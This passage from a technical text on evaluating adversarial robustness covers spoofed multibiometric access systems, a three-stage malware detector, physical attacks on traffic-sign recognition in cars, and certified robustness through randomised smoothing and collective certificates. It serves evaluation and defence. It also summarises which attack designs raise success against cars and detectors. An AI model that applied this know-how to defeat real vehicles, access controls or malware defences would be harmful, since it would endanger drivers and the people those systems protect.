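where $S^G$ and $S^I$ are randomly drawn genuine and impostor scores and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Larger values of $\alpha$ represent better fakes. An evaluator can use this model to see how a system would respond to better fakes than those in the laboratory. Under the sum rule, simulating the strongest known fake faces gave an acceptance rate of 39.5 percent, compared with 15.3 percent for the real ones in the test.

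Wild and colleagues combined one face with four fingerprints. With the sum rule, the equal error rate (EER) rose from 0 to 2.32 percent when one of the five samples was fake and to 12.24 percent when all were. Taking the median score limited the effect of a single fake, with an EER of 0.42 percent with no fakes, 0.87 percent with one and 1.20 percent with two. An EER is calculated with a threshold chosen to suit each attack, whereas an installed system has to keep the same threshold, so these figures are hard to compare with the much worse ones from Biggio and colleagues.

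The two studies also differ on which trait is more dangerous to fake. Under the sum rule, Wild and colleagues found an EER of 7.33 percent when the faked trait was always the face and 1.19 percent when it was always a finger. In the other study, fake fingerprints succeeded more often than fake faces. The studies used different matchers and fakes, so an evaluator has to test each trait on the system being evaluated.

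Rejecting anyone with a sample that looks fake can turn away many genuine users. When Wild and colleagues tried this with five samples, the equal error rate was about 22 percent because the liveness checks' false alarms added up. If each check wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine samples and the errors are independent, about 23 percent of genuine users will have at least one of their five samples flagged.

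### Evidence from a multi-stage malware detector

The most detailed recent comparison of testing a system's parts and testing the whole system is a study of antivirus software. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a detector with three stages. The first looks for signatures, which are byte patterns from known malware. The second uses a machine-learning model to examine the file without running it, and the third uses another model to examine the program's behaviour in an emulator. In the standard version, malware has to evade all three stages.

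Researchers altered 700 malicious programs under four assumptions about what the attacker knows, and counted an attack as successful if any of several methods got a program through. In the standard version, signatures stopped about 75 percent of attacks when the attacker didn't know them, even if the attacker had a copy of the second stage's model. When the attacker knew the signatures, they stopped only about 25 percent. Testing only the second stage would have missed both the protection that signatures provide and how much of it depends on keeping them secret.

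Faster versions of the detector let the second stage clear a program if it classifies the program as harmless with high confidence. This saves several seconds per program, but malware can then get through without reaching the third stage. The fastest version to train still detected about 96 percent of ordinary malware with about 1 percent false alarms, but it was in the least robust group. The developers had trained its third stage on only 3,373 behaviour reports, compared with 67,611 for the standard version, and that stage stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. Ponte and colleagues conclude that the system's robustness "is not the sum of the robustness of its levels".

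These results probably overstate the robustness of all the versions. The researchers designed their attacks against only the first two stages, or stand-ins for them, then tested the altered programs on the whole detector. Optimising against the whole detector would have taken too long because emulation takes about eight seconds per program. An attacker with more time could do at least as well.

Access systems can have the same kind of shortcut. *Evaluation of serial and parallel multibiometric system under spoofing attacks* found that systems checking face and fingerprint one after the other are also vulnerable to a single fake. If a door skips the fingerprint check after a face match with a very high score, one excellent mask is enough to open it. The evaluator should list that mask as a separate way in, as with the vault's emergency override, and test it against the settings the door uses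 in operation.

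## Testing attacks that must keep succeeding over time

An attack on a road sign has to work repeatedly, because a car's camera photographs the sign dozens of times as the car approaches. Researchers usually score such an attack by the share of video frames in which it fools the detector, the model that finds and labels objects in each image. This score doesn't show when during the approach the attack failed, and it doesn't account for what the car has stored from earlier frames.

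### Cars that remember a sign until they pass it

In 2025, researchers published the first large-scale test of such attacks on production cars. In three of the four car models they tested, the sign-recognition system had a spatial memory that kept each recognised sign until the car passed it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed every time the system could detect it, whereas one success is enough to make the car register a sign that isn't there.

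The researchers therefore designed new measures of success that account for the memory. Suppose the system has $n$ opportunities to detect a sign. Let $h_i$ be the chance that an attack hides a real sign at opportunity $i$, and $a_i$ the chance that the system accepts a fake one. The real sign stays hidden only if the attack works all $n$ times, and the fake fails only if the system rejects it all $n$ times. If the opportunities are independent,

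$$P(\text{hidden})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}h_i,\qquad P(\text{fake accepted})=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i).$$

If both attacks have a 90 percent chance of success at each of ten opportunities, the hiding attack, which must succeed every time, works on only $0.9^{10}$, or 35 percent, of approaches. The fake, which needs to succeed only once, fails on about one approach in ten billion. At 20 percent per opportunity, hiding almost never works, but the car still accepts the fake on 89 percent of approaches, so a low frame-level success rate does not show that the car resists fakes.

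### When neighbouring frames succeed or fail together

Neighbouring frames show nearly the same image, so their outcomes are rarely independent. A simple model of this is a two-state Markov chain, in which each outcome depends only on the one before. Let $h$ be the chance of hiding the sign at any one opportunity and $\rho$ the correlation between neighbouring outcomes. After a success, the next attempt succeeds with probability $h+(1-h)\rho$, so

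$$P(\text{hidden})=h\,[h+(1-h)\rho]^{\,n-1}.$$

The same reasoning gives the chance that a fake fails every time. For ten opportunities at 90 percent each, the results are:

| Correlation between neighbouring outcomes | Real sign stays hidden | Car accepts the fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 99.95% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 98% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |

Correlation of this kind helps an attacker who needs an unbroken run of successes, but other patterns can hurt that attacker. For example, an attack that always succeeds at nine opportunities and always fails at the tenth also averages 90 percent, but it never hides the sign from a car with this memory.

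Treating frames as independent can make hiding a sign look much harder than it is. A car travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h) takes about 45 frames to cover 30 metres at 20 frames per second. If all 45 were independent, an attack that works in 90 percent of frames would hide the sign in all of them on fewer than 1 percent of approaches. *The missing link* (2021), which concerns safety arguments for automated driving, calls for an explicit expression linking the probability of single-frame errors to that of a dangerous sequence, and allows the link to vary with driving conditions.

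Runs of perception errors can be dangerous even without an attacker. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) used a two-state Markov chain to make a simulated car fail to detect the vehicle ahead. Raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only until the rate reached about 75 percent. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect, and the car could often avoid a collision at a low detection rate if the gaps were short.

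### What happened on the road

The 2025 road tests covered 30 combinations of attack, car, sign and stand-in model (the model used to design the attack), with three runs of each. Two combinations (6.67 percent) succeeded, whereas the original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6 percent.

Memory is probably only part of the reason. The attackers had designed their signs against other models, so some attacks may have failed on the cars in every frame. The same researchers provided better evidence about memory when they applied the new measure to hiding attacks that had scored about 50 to 90 percent. The scores fell to 6.6 percent or less. But if an attack's successes and failures are correlated across frames, multiplying the success rates for each frame exaggerates the drop.

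Three runs are also too few to estimate the success rate of any one combination precisely. An attack that fails all three could still have a true success rate of up to 63 percent, and one that works all three times could have a rate as low as 37 percent (one-sided 95 percent limits). Some attacks worked every time against particular functions of particular cars, so the low overall figure doesn't mean those cars are safe. One of the four models had no spatial memory, so an evaluator can't assume that a new car has it.

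Later tests of fake signs had very different results. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art but that detectors mistake for road signs. They drove cars from two leading brands past the pictures ten times in each scenario. Between runs they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, because a sign stored on one run could otherwise count as a success on the next. A 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign appeared on the car's display in 97 percent of runs.

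This fits the prediction that faking is easier than hiding, but it doesn't show how much the memory helped. In separate outdoor tests on an ordinary detector, the fake speed limit worked in over 96 percent of frames both by day and by night, so it would probably have fooled a car without memory too. A sign on a display also doesn't prove the car would slow down.

### Why an early detection counts for more than a late one

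An attack that hides a stop sign from a driving system must keep working until the car is too close to brake in time. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested how much this requirement affects such attacks in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They printed attacked signs, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often four detectors missed them in each of nine distance ranges. They then simulated driving, with the car's software randomly losing each detection at the rate measured for that distance.

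The strongest attack, RP2 against the detector YOLOv2, made the detector miss the sign 71.2 percent of the time. But none of the existing attacks made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, the speeds at which it stopped reliably for an unaltered sign. With ten runs per setting, this result is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26 percent in any one setting.

The measurements for YOLOv2 show how misleading the 71.2 percent is:

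| Distance from the sign | 4–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–45 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames in which the detector missed the unaltered sign | 0% | 0% | 28.7% | 68.7% | 100% |
| Frames in which it missed the attacked sign | 41.8% | 10.0% | 23.8% | 65.4% | 99.9–100% |

The score is an unweighted average over nine ranges, five of them beyond 20 metres, where the detector couldn't find even an unaltered sign. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The attack worked only within 10 metres, which is too late to matter much for braking. Evaluators should always report the miss rate for unaltered signs next to the attack's score.

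### Short memories

The simulated car also had a tracker, which links detections of the same object across frames. Trackers commonly accept an object after a few detections in a row and drop it after a longer run of misses. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes recommended settings of 6 frames to accept an object and 60 to drop it, at 30 frames per second. The paper concludes that an attack on the detector must succeed in over 98 percent of frames, because fooling it in 59 frames out of 60 is not enough.

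That percentage is not a reliable threshold. If frames are independent, an attack with a 98.3 percent success rate per frame has only a 36 percent chance of succeeding on every frame in a given stretch of 60. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take a per-frame rate of 99.9 percent. But an attack that hides an object for 60 frames in a row and then fails for the next 540 also makes the tracker drop the object, even though its average success rate is 10 percent. The evaluator therefore has to find the longest unbroken run of successful frames.

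An attacker can also exploit the memory of a car's tracker. Jia and colleagues' attack erases a vehicle's true position from the detector's output and inserts a false one slightly to the side. The tracker then estimates that the vehicle is moving sideways and keeps following that false path after the attack stops. On 20 video clips, altering three consecutive frames worked nearly every time, whereas attacks that only hid the vehicle worked at most about 25 percent of the time. The researchers altered the video digitally, so the result doesn't show that a printed pattern could do the same on a road.

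### Designing the attack for the whole system

Wang and colleagues then changed how the attacks on stop signs practise on images. Earlier attacks gave equal weight to every size at which the sign might appear, but a car approaching at a steady speed doesn't. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s=fL/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the car starts at distance $D_0$ and travels at speed $v$ with $\eta$ frames per second, the number of frames before the sign reaches size $s$ is

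$$F(s)=\frac{\eta}{v}\left(D_0-\frac{fL}{s}\right),\qquad \frac{dF}{ds}=\frac{\eta fL}{v\,s^2}.$$

Halving the size therefore quadruples its weight. The researchers also left out distances at which the car could no longer stop or the detector couldn't see a normal sign.

Together, the two changes raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average. Against YOLOv2 at 25 mph, the rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, although the overall frame-level score rose only from 71.2 to 87.8 percent. Within the distances that matter for braking, the frame-level score rose from 33.1 to 84.6 percent. A redesigned attack on another detector, YOLOv3, scored 70.4 percent overall, slightly less than the original attack on YOLOv2, and made the car run the sign in every trial at 30 mph.

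The finding that existing attacks cause no violations also depends on the car's settings. When Wang and colleagues tried different trackers and brakes at 35 mph, one of the original attacks caused violations in 20 percent of runs with one tracker and 50 percent with another when the car braked gently. With hard braking it caused none. At the gentle rate of 3.4 m/s², the car needs about 36 metres to stop from that speed, so it has to recognise the sign while the sign still looks small. The detector found even unaltered signs in only about a quarter of frames at 35 to 40 metres, so the attack may not have caused all of these violations.

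Because the simulator drew each missed detection independently, it probably made long runs of misses too rare. An attack that hides the sign in 60 percent of frames has about a 5 percent chance of hiding it in six given consecutive frames if misses are independent, but up to a 60 percent chance if misses cluster. The results may therefore understate what the original attacks can do.

More recent simulations confirm that timing matters. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a car travelling at 85 km/h failed to stop at an attacked stop sign, but this small demonstration gives no success rate. In ten simulated runs per attack, fake stop signs made by Ma and colleagues caused the car to stop every time, while three sets of older fakes never did. At least one of the older fakes fooled the detector only at close range, so even an attack that needs just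 one success must achieve it early.

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) simulated a car that begins to stop after detecting a stop sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. The simulation used the attack that Wang and colleagues designed for the whole system. Without a defence, the car missed more stops as its speed rose from 20 to 40 km/h. One likely reason is that a faster car captures fewer frames over the same distance. At the simulation's 20 frames per second, the car captures about 29 frames over eight metres at 20 km/h but only 14 at 40 km/h. If an attack has a 90 percent chance of hiding the sign in each frame, independently of the others, the chance of fewer than three detections is 43 percent at the lower speed and 84 percent at the higher one.

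Wu and colleagues also tested a printed version outdoors. It had no effect between 20 and 12 metres, but hid the sign in 78 percent of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in all of them between 8 and 4. A car with spatial memory would already have stored the sign by the time it came within 12 metres.

### Finding out what the system remembers

An evaluator should therefore establish what the system remembers before choosing a measure. One way is to let the car recognise a genuine sign on a closed track, then cover the sign and check whether the car still registers it. Repeating this with the car stationary shows whether the memory lasts until the car passes the sign or expires after a few seconds. Uncovering a sign for longer and longer periods shows how long the system must see it before accepting it.

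| What the system does | A hiding attack succeeds if | A fake succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a sign until the car passes it | The system never accepts the sign in time | The system accepts the fake once, early enough |
| Drops a sign after a run of misses | The system never accepts the sign, or drops it and doesn't accept it again in time | The system accepts the fake and still holds it when the car has to act |
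| Keeps nothing | The detector misses the sign whenever the car has to act on it | The detector reports the fake when the car has to act |

How early a car must recognise a sign depends on the sign. Recognising a stop sign from five metres away is usually too late, but a car that recognises a speed limit sign at that distance can still obey the limit afterwards. An attacker therefore has to hide a speed limit sign for longer, and the frames captured within ten metres of it, which hardly matter for a stop sign, can determine whether the attack succeeds.

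The evaluator should then count successes over whole approaches, at several speeds and with the memory cleared between runs. If an attack fails on all of 59 independent approaches, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that its true success rate under those conditions is below 5 percent. Three approaches are too few to support such a claim, even if they contain thousands of frames.

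## Proving that a combined goal is out of reach

Testing a system with attacks can only put an upper limit on its robustness, because a better attack may succeed where those failed. Being sure that an attacker can't cause all the required misclassifications at once takes a proof that also covers attacks nobody has tried.

A certificate proves, for one input and one limit on the change, that the attacker's goal is out of reach. A single successful attack on that input within the limit would show that the certificate is wrong. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that no single attack can refute a measured robust accuracy, because a score of 75 percent, for example, already includes failures on a quarter of inputs.

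### Certifying only the harmful errors

Most certificates rule out every error on an input, including errors that are useless to the attacker. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, proposed ruling out only the harmful ones. They use a cost matrix $C$, in which $C_{st}$ is the harm done when an attacker gets an input of class $s$ classified as $t$, with zeros for harmless errors. For burglars who need to pass as any employee, the matrix has a 1 for each pair of burglar and employee and a 0 everywhere else.

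For each harmful target, their program calculates a lower limit on how far the true class's logit stays ahead of the target's under every permitted change. If the limit is above zero, no permitted change can produce that error. They then average the costs of the errors that the program fails to rule out:

$$\text{robust cost}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} C_{y_i t}\;\mathbb{1}\big[\text{no proof that } x_i \text{ cannot become } t\big],$$

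where the $N$ inputs come from classes with at least one harmful target.

Zhang and Evans also trained networks to lower this cost. When they trained a network against all errors, 10.08 percent of handwritten fours could not be proved safe from being misread as nines. Training against that one error cut the figure to 1.02 percent without reducing ordinary accuracy. In a test modelled on cheque forgery, the cost of reading a digit as a larger one was the square of the difference, and training reduced the average cost from 2.245 to 0.947. Zhang and Evans call their models toys, and their method doesn't work on large networks.

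A cost matrix also can't express the vault's goal, because it adds up individual errors. Suppose that for each of three burglars, there is one employee the program can't rule out. The robust cost is 1 whether that employee is the same for all three burglars or different for each, but the burglars can open the vault only if the employees are different.

### The certified radius for a set of targets

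Xin and colleagues apply the same idea to larger networks through randomised smoothing, which works with any classifier. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, classifies each copy and outputs the class with the most votes. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) finds that smoothing still handles large models and datasets better than exact methods do.

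A small change to the photograph shifts all the noisy copies by the same small amount, so it can't alter the vote shares much. Let $p_A$ be the share of the leading class and $p_t$ the share of a target $t$. After a change of size $d$ under the $\ell_2$ norm, the new shares satisfy

$$p_A' \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma\big),\qquad p_t' \le \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_t)+d/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The target can't win while the first limit is above the second. They meet at the pair radius,

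$$r_t=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_t)\Big].$$

The group radius uses the same formula with the largest vote share of any harmful class, and the standard radius uses the largest share of any other class. Adding classes to a set never lowers its largest share, so it never increases the radius, which proves the order described earlier.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, and a burglar's photograph gets 80 percent of the votes for the burglar's own class and 15 percent for another burglar. The most likely harmful class is the head cashier, with 5 percent. The two radii are

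$$r_{\text{standard}}=0.25\,(0.84+1.04)\approx 0.47,\qquad r_{\text{harmful}}=0.25\,(0.84+1.64)\approx 0.62.$$

After a change of size 0.5, the burglar's own class still has at least 44 percent of the votes. The other burglar could have up to 49 percent, but the cashier can have at most 26 percent. The change might make the system confuse the two burglars, but it can't make the system recognise either of them as the cashier.

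Xin and colleagues set the radius to zero when the system misclassifies the unaltered photograph. This is stricter than necessary for the vault, since the proof works whenever the leading class is harmless. For a burglar who isn't enrolled, the leading class would usually be "no match".

### Estimating the radius

Nobody can calculate the exact vote shares, so Xin and colleagues estimate them from samples:

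1. A small set of noisy copies determines the leading class.
2. A larger, fresh set provides the vote counts.
3. The program calculates a lower confidence limit for the leading class, with error probability $\alpha/2$, and an upper limit for each of the $m$ harmful classes, with error probability $\alpha/(2m)$.
4. It puts the lower limit and the highest upper limit into the formula for the radius. It also calculates the usual estimate of the standard radius, which assumes that all remaining votes go to one rival, and returns the larger result. If neither is above zero, it abstains.

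The error probabilities in step 3 add up to $\alpha$, so the group estimate is valid with confidence of at least $1-\alpha$. With ten employees, 10,000 copies that produce exactly the vote shares above, and $\alpha$ set to 0.1 percent, the group estimate is about 0.59 and the usual one about 0.40. Choosing the larger of the two raises the bound on the total error probability to $1.5\alpha$, so the guaranteed confidence falls to $1-1.5\alpha$. An evaluator can correct this by running the program with two thirds of the intended $\alpha$.

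The same noisy copies provide a limit for every employee, so adding targets requires no more runs of the model. But smoothing typically takes tens of thousands of runs per image, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), which presents a partly analytic version that cuts the computation by nearly a factor of ten. The bank also has to install the smoothed system, because the proof doesn't apply to the original classifier without the noise and voting.

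### What training for the harmful errors achieved

Xin and colleagues' training method, Margin-CS, combines the ordinary loss on noisy images with a penalty for small certified radii. It gives serious errors more weight. It excludes images that the model gets wrong and images whose radius already exceeds a chosen threshold, to focus on those where a little more margin would help.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.5$ and changes of size 0.5. When only one kind of error mattered, they certified 92.4 percent of the relevant images, compared with 58.0 percent for the best method that treats all errors alike. Ordinary accuracy, about 67 percent, didn't fall. Giving the sensitive class more weight in an existing method reached 80.4 percent, which means much of the gain doesn't require the new penalty. When any error on one class mattered, this simpler approach did almost as well, certifying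 53.5 percent compared with 54.8.

Compared with Zhang and Evans's method at a smaller change of 0.25, Margin-CS certified a similar share (93.5 and 92.4 percent) but was more accurate (80.9 percent compared with 61.2). Results were much weaker on photographs of skin lesions, where Margin-CS certified 34.4 percent of the sensitive images, still the best of the methods tested. None of these experiments involved faces.

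### From pair radii to the vault

Xin and colleagues certify one input at a time, but their pair radii are enough to prove that burglars can't open a vault. For one photograph of each burglar and a limit $\varepsilon$ on the change to each, the evaluator marks every burglar-employee pair whose certified radius is at most $\varepsilon$. The marked pairs include every pair that an attack within this limit could achieve. If they reach fewer employees than the policy requires, no such attack can open the vault. Under a ban on reuse, the same conclusion also follows if the marked pairs contain no large enough matching.

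Suppose the vault needs three employees and the pair radii are as follows, with all other employees above 0.9:

| | Employee $e_1$ | Employee $e_2$ | Employee $e_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar $b_1$ | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Burglar $b_2$ | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Burglar $b_3$ | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the evaluator finds that all three burglars might pass as $e_1$, and that $b_1$ might also pass as $e_2$. Burglars can impersonate at most two employees, so the vault stays shut even if they can return under other names. With such reuse, the vault stays shut up to 0.57, where $b_1$ might pass as a third employee. Without reuse, it stays shut up to 0.66, where the easiest combination of three different burglars might succeed, with $b_3$ as $e_1$, $b_2$ as $e_2$ and $b_1$ as $e_3$. A certificate that no burglar can pass as any employee would hold only up to 0.31.

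The same calculation works for any family of sets. Each set is out of reach until the attacker can achieve its hardest pair, and the attacker will choose the set whose hardest pair is easiest. The certified radius for the whole goal is therefore

$$R=\min_i\ \max_{(s,t)\in I_i} r(s,t).$$

This method needs no assumption about which successes tend to occur together, but the evaluator has to apply it to each draw of photographs separately. Average certification rates give a much weaker guarantee. With three burglars and ten employees, there are 30 burglar-employee pairs. If each pair lacks a certificate on 5 percent of draws, up to 1.5 employees are within reach on average. By the limit derived earlier for a vault that needs three employees, the burglars might succeed on up to half the draws.

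A missing certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists, so the evaluator should report certificates and attacks together. If certificates rule out the goal on 70 percent of the draws tested and attacks achieve it on 10 percent, the system's robustness on those draws is between 70 and 90 percent. Stronger attacks or better proofs may resolve the remaining 20 percent.

### Keeping many certificates valid together

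The proof for the vault fails if any certificate it relies on is wrong. If the evaluator uses the confidence limits in step 3 for every employee, all ten pair radii for one photograph are valid together with confidence at least $1-\alpha$. For three photographs, the total error probability is at most $3\alpha$, or 0.3 percent in the example. For 1,000 draws with new photographs each time, this bound would be $3{,}000\alpha$, which is above 100 percent and therefore useless. If the draws reuse 26 photographs of each burglar, the bound is $78\alpha$, or 7.8 percent, because there are only 78 photographs in total.

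Dividing the intended total error probability by the number of photographs solves the problem. With 3,000 photographs and a total error probability of 0.1 percent, the radius in the worked case falls only from 0.59 to 0.57, with no extra noisy copies. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even the usual error rate of below 0.1 percent makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and favours certificates that don't involve sampling. The small loss of radius suggests that the error rate alone is a weak reason to reject smoothing for a vault.

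The equal division is called the Bonferroni correction. Holm's correction starts with the claims that have the strongest evidence and becomes less strict after each success. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) compared the two when certifying the label of every pixel in an image. The results were usually almost the same, but Holm's correction gained up to 2 percent in some settings and took less than a tenth of a second longer, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni.

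### What a distance limit leaves out

The certified radii are small compared with the disguises that burglars might wear. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every value changes by the same amount, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.62 covers a change of at most $0.62/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.4/255, per value, using the conversion in *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025). The common budget of 8/255 is about 20 times larger. If printed spectacle frames cover 5 percent of the picture and change each value there by 0.3, the change has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 26, more than 40 times the radius. Turning the head can also change many pixels by a large amount.

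A certificate can use a more suitable measure of change. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2022) uses an image generator to vary pose, age, gender, smile and glasses, and adapts randomised smoothing to those five features. Its guarantees cover only faces that the generator can produce, so they would not cover an unusual mask.

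Pérez and colleagues found that three face-recognition systems correctly recognised between 71 and 85 percent of faces under one of their attacks, but the share they could certify within the same limits was "remarkably low". They conclude that stronger attacks can fool these systems. They may be right, but the share could also be low because the developers had not trained the systems to cope with the noise that smoothing adds.

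Certificates are also easy to misuse in a working system. Cullen and colleagues stress that a wrong output can also be certified. If a burglar's disguise makes the camera output "head cashier" with a large majority of votes, the radius around that image will be large even though the output is wrong. The evaluator should therefore calculate radii from unaltered photographs of possible attackers, and the bank shouldn't treat a large radius at the door as evidence of identity. The bank also shouldn't show the radii to visitors, because attackers can use them to guide a search.

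### Several outputs from one shared input

When an attacker can alter each image independently, one certificate per image is appropriate. An attacker who must change several outputs for a single image has less freedom, because all the outputs depend on the same altered image. Certifying each output separately ignores this restriction and underestimates the system's robustness.

Suppose an attacker may change four words in a collection of linked documents that a program sorts by topic. Altering a document's label takes at least three changes in that document or its neighbours, and documents A and B have no neighbours in common. Neither label can be certified on its own, because four changes might be enough to alter it. But altering both labels takes at least six changes, so at least one must stay the same.

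For outputs $f_n$ and permitted altered inputs $x'$, the difference is whether the attacker may choose a new $x'$ for each output:

$$\sum_n \min_{x'}\mathbb{1}\big[f_n(x')=f_n(x)\big]\;\le\;\min_{x'}\sum_n \mathbb{1}\big[f_n(x')=f_n(x)\big].$$

The left side counts the outputs that are safe when each is attacked separately, and the right side is the minimum number that survive any single altered input. A collective certificate is a proven lower bound on the right side.

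Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, calculate such a limit from separate certificates. Let $p_n$ be the smallest number of changes for which output $n$ has no certificate, and $\mathcal{N}_n$ the part of the input that can affect it. Their program divides a total of $B$ changes among the parts of the input, with $b_m$ changes in part $m$, to make as many outputs as possible lose their certificates:

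$$\max_{b,t}\sum_n t_n\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{m\in\mathcal{N}_n} b_m\ge p_n t_n,\qquad \sum_m b_m\le B,\qquad t_n\in\{0,1\}.$$

The evaluator computes an upper bound on how many outputs an attack can change together. To certify that an all-of goal is out of reach, the evaluator counts only the outputs the attacker needs to change. If the attacker needs a vehicle to miss both a cyclist and a stop sign, proving that at least one of the two detections survives is enough to rule out the attack.

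On Citeseer, a network of 2,110 scientific papers linked by citations, the collective method raised the average certifiable number of deleted features from 7 to 351. Each certificate took 0.29 seconds to compute. The average weights each number of deletions by the share of labels still certified, so large numbers can raise it a lot even when only some labels remain certified. An average of 351 therefore doesn't mean that every paper's label is certified against 351 deletions. On another network, Cora-ML, at least half the labels stayed certified for up to 39 deletions with the collective method and 6 without it.

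The gain from collective certification depends on different outputs using different parts of the input. If every output uses the whole image and has an ordinary certified radius, one change of size $\varepsilon$ can exceed every radius smaller than $\varepsilon$ at once, and the collective method gives the same count as separate certificates. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses different noise for each region's output, with little noise in the parts of the image that matter most to that output and more elsewhere. The resulting certificates show where each output is sensitive and how large a change it can withstand.

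For example, let $b_L$ and $b_R$ be the sums of squared changes in the left and right halves of an image. Suppose the left output is safe while $b_L+0.1\,b_R<1$, and the right output is safe while $0.1\,b_L+b_R<1$. Altering either output alone might take a total change $b_L+b_R$ of only 1, but altering both takes at least about 1.82. An attacker limited to a total of 1.5 therefore can't alter both.

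In one comparison, using a network that labelled every pixel of a photograph, combining the certificates this way raised the largest change they could cover from 0.45 to 1.15. The method used 15 kinds of noise, so it needed 15 times as many noisy images. Ordinary smoothing did better in most settings when given the same total number of images. Localised smoothing is therefore worth trying mainly when outputs depend strongly on nearby parts of the input.

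Other researchers have extended collective certificates to different attacks. Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, consider an attacker who adds fake nodes to a graph. When the number of fake nodes equaled 5 percent of the nodes in Citeseer, a collective certificate covered 81.2 percent of the predicted labels, while separate certificates covered none. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) applies the same reasoning to attackers who alter training labels, since they must choose one set of false labels for all later predictions.

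Burglars who put a sticker over the camera's lens face a similar restriction, because the same change affects every photograph. Separate certificates remain valid but may be too pessimistic, since they allow a different change for each burglar. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) presents a verifier for changes that several inputs share. It compares how the inputs pass through every layer of the network, so it can rule out combinations of errors that separate certificates cannot.

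## Lowering the attacker's success by retraining or by changing the access policy

If tests show that burglars could open the vault too often, the bank can retrain its face-recognition model or change the vault's access rules. Lin and colleagues tried a new training method, and their results also show the effect of one rule change, a ban on posing as more than one employee.

### Training against the errors that matter

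Ordinary adversarial training teaches a model to classify every attacked input correctly, which is more than the bank needs. Lin and colleagues therefore allow the model to misclassify an attacked photograph as anyone except a protected employee. Like the cost-sensitive training described earlier, their method focuses on preventing harmful errors, but it gives no proof that attacks will fail.

Each training batch has two parts. The first contains unaltered photographs of everybody, which the model learns to classify by minimising the usual cross-entropy loss. The second contains only photographs of the burglars. The program attacks these with the MDMUL loss, which targets all the employees at once, because attacking each employee separately would be too slow to repeat throughout training. The sizes of the two parts are roughly proportional to the numbers of such photographs in the training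 set. With five burglars among 60 people and equally many photographs of each person, there would be one attacked photograph for every 12 unaltered ones.

For the attacked photographs, training minimises

$$\ell_{\text{MDTRAIN}}=\kappa\sum_{t\in T}\max\big(0,\ z_t+\eta-\max_{i\notin T} z_i\big),$$

where $T$ is the set of protected classes, $\eta$ is the same tiny constant as before and $\kappa$ sets the weight of this loss. The loss is zero when some unprotected class has a larger logit than every employee.

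Suppose an attacked photograph gets logits of 3 for the burglar's own class, 5 for another burglar, 6 for the head cashier and 4 for a manager. Only the cashier scores above 5, so the loss is $\kappa(6-5)=\kappa$. If training lowers the cashier's logit to 4.9, the loss becomes zero, even though the model now outputs the wrong burglar. The cross-entropy loss over these four classes would still be about 2.9, so ordinary adversarial training would keep correcting a harmless error.

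The loss reaches zero as soon as every employee's score is even slightly behind, and a stronger attack might close such a small gap. A developer could replace $\eta$ with a larger margin. The loss also does not account for the rule that three employees must approve. It penalises every photograph that passes as an employee, so it makes the vault harder to open only by making single impersonations rarer.

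Lin and colleagues contradict themselves on how to choose $\kappa$. They expect a larger value to increase robustness and reduce ordinary accuracy, but suggest a large value for developers who want to keep accuracy very high and gain some robustness. Those developers need a small value, because $\kappa$ multiplies only the loss on attacked photographs. Lin and colleagues chose their own value by testing a range on separate validation images.

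### Three results to check together

A model that never outputs "stop sign" can't mistake a speed-limit sign for one, but it also misses every real stop sign. Average accuracy may barely reveal this problem. If a bank enrols 1,000 people and has the same number of test photographs of each, a model that never recognises the three who can open the vault loses at most 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. Lin and colleagues therefore measure accuracy on all unaltered inputs and on those from the protected classes, as well as robustness against the attacker's goal.

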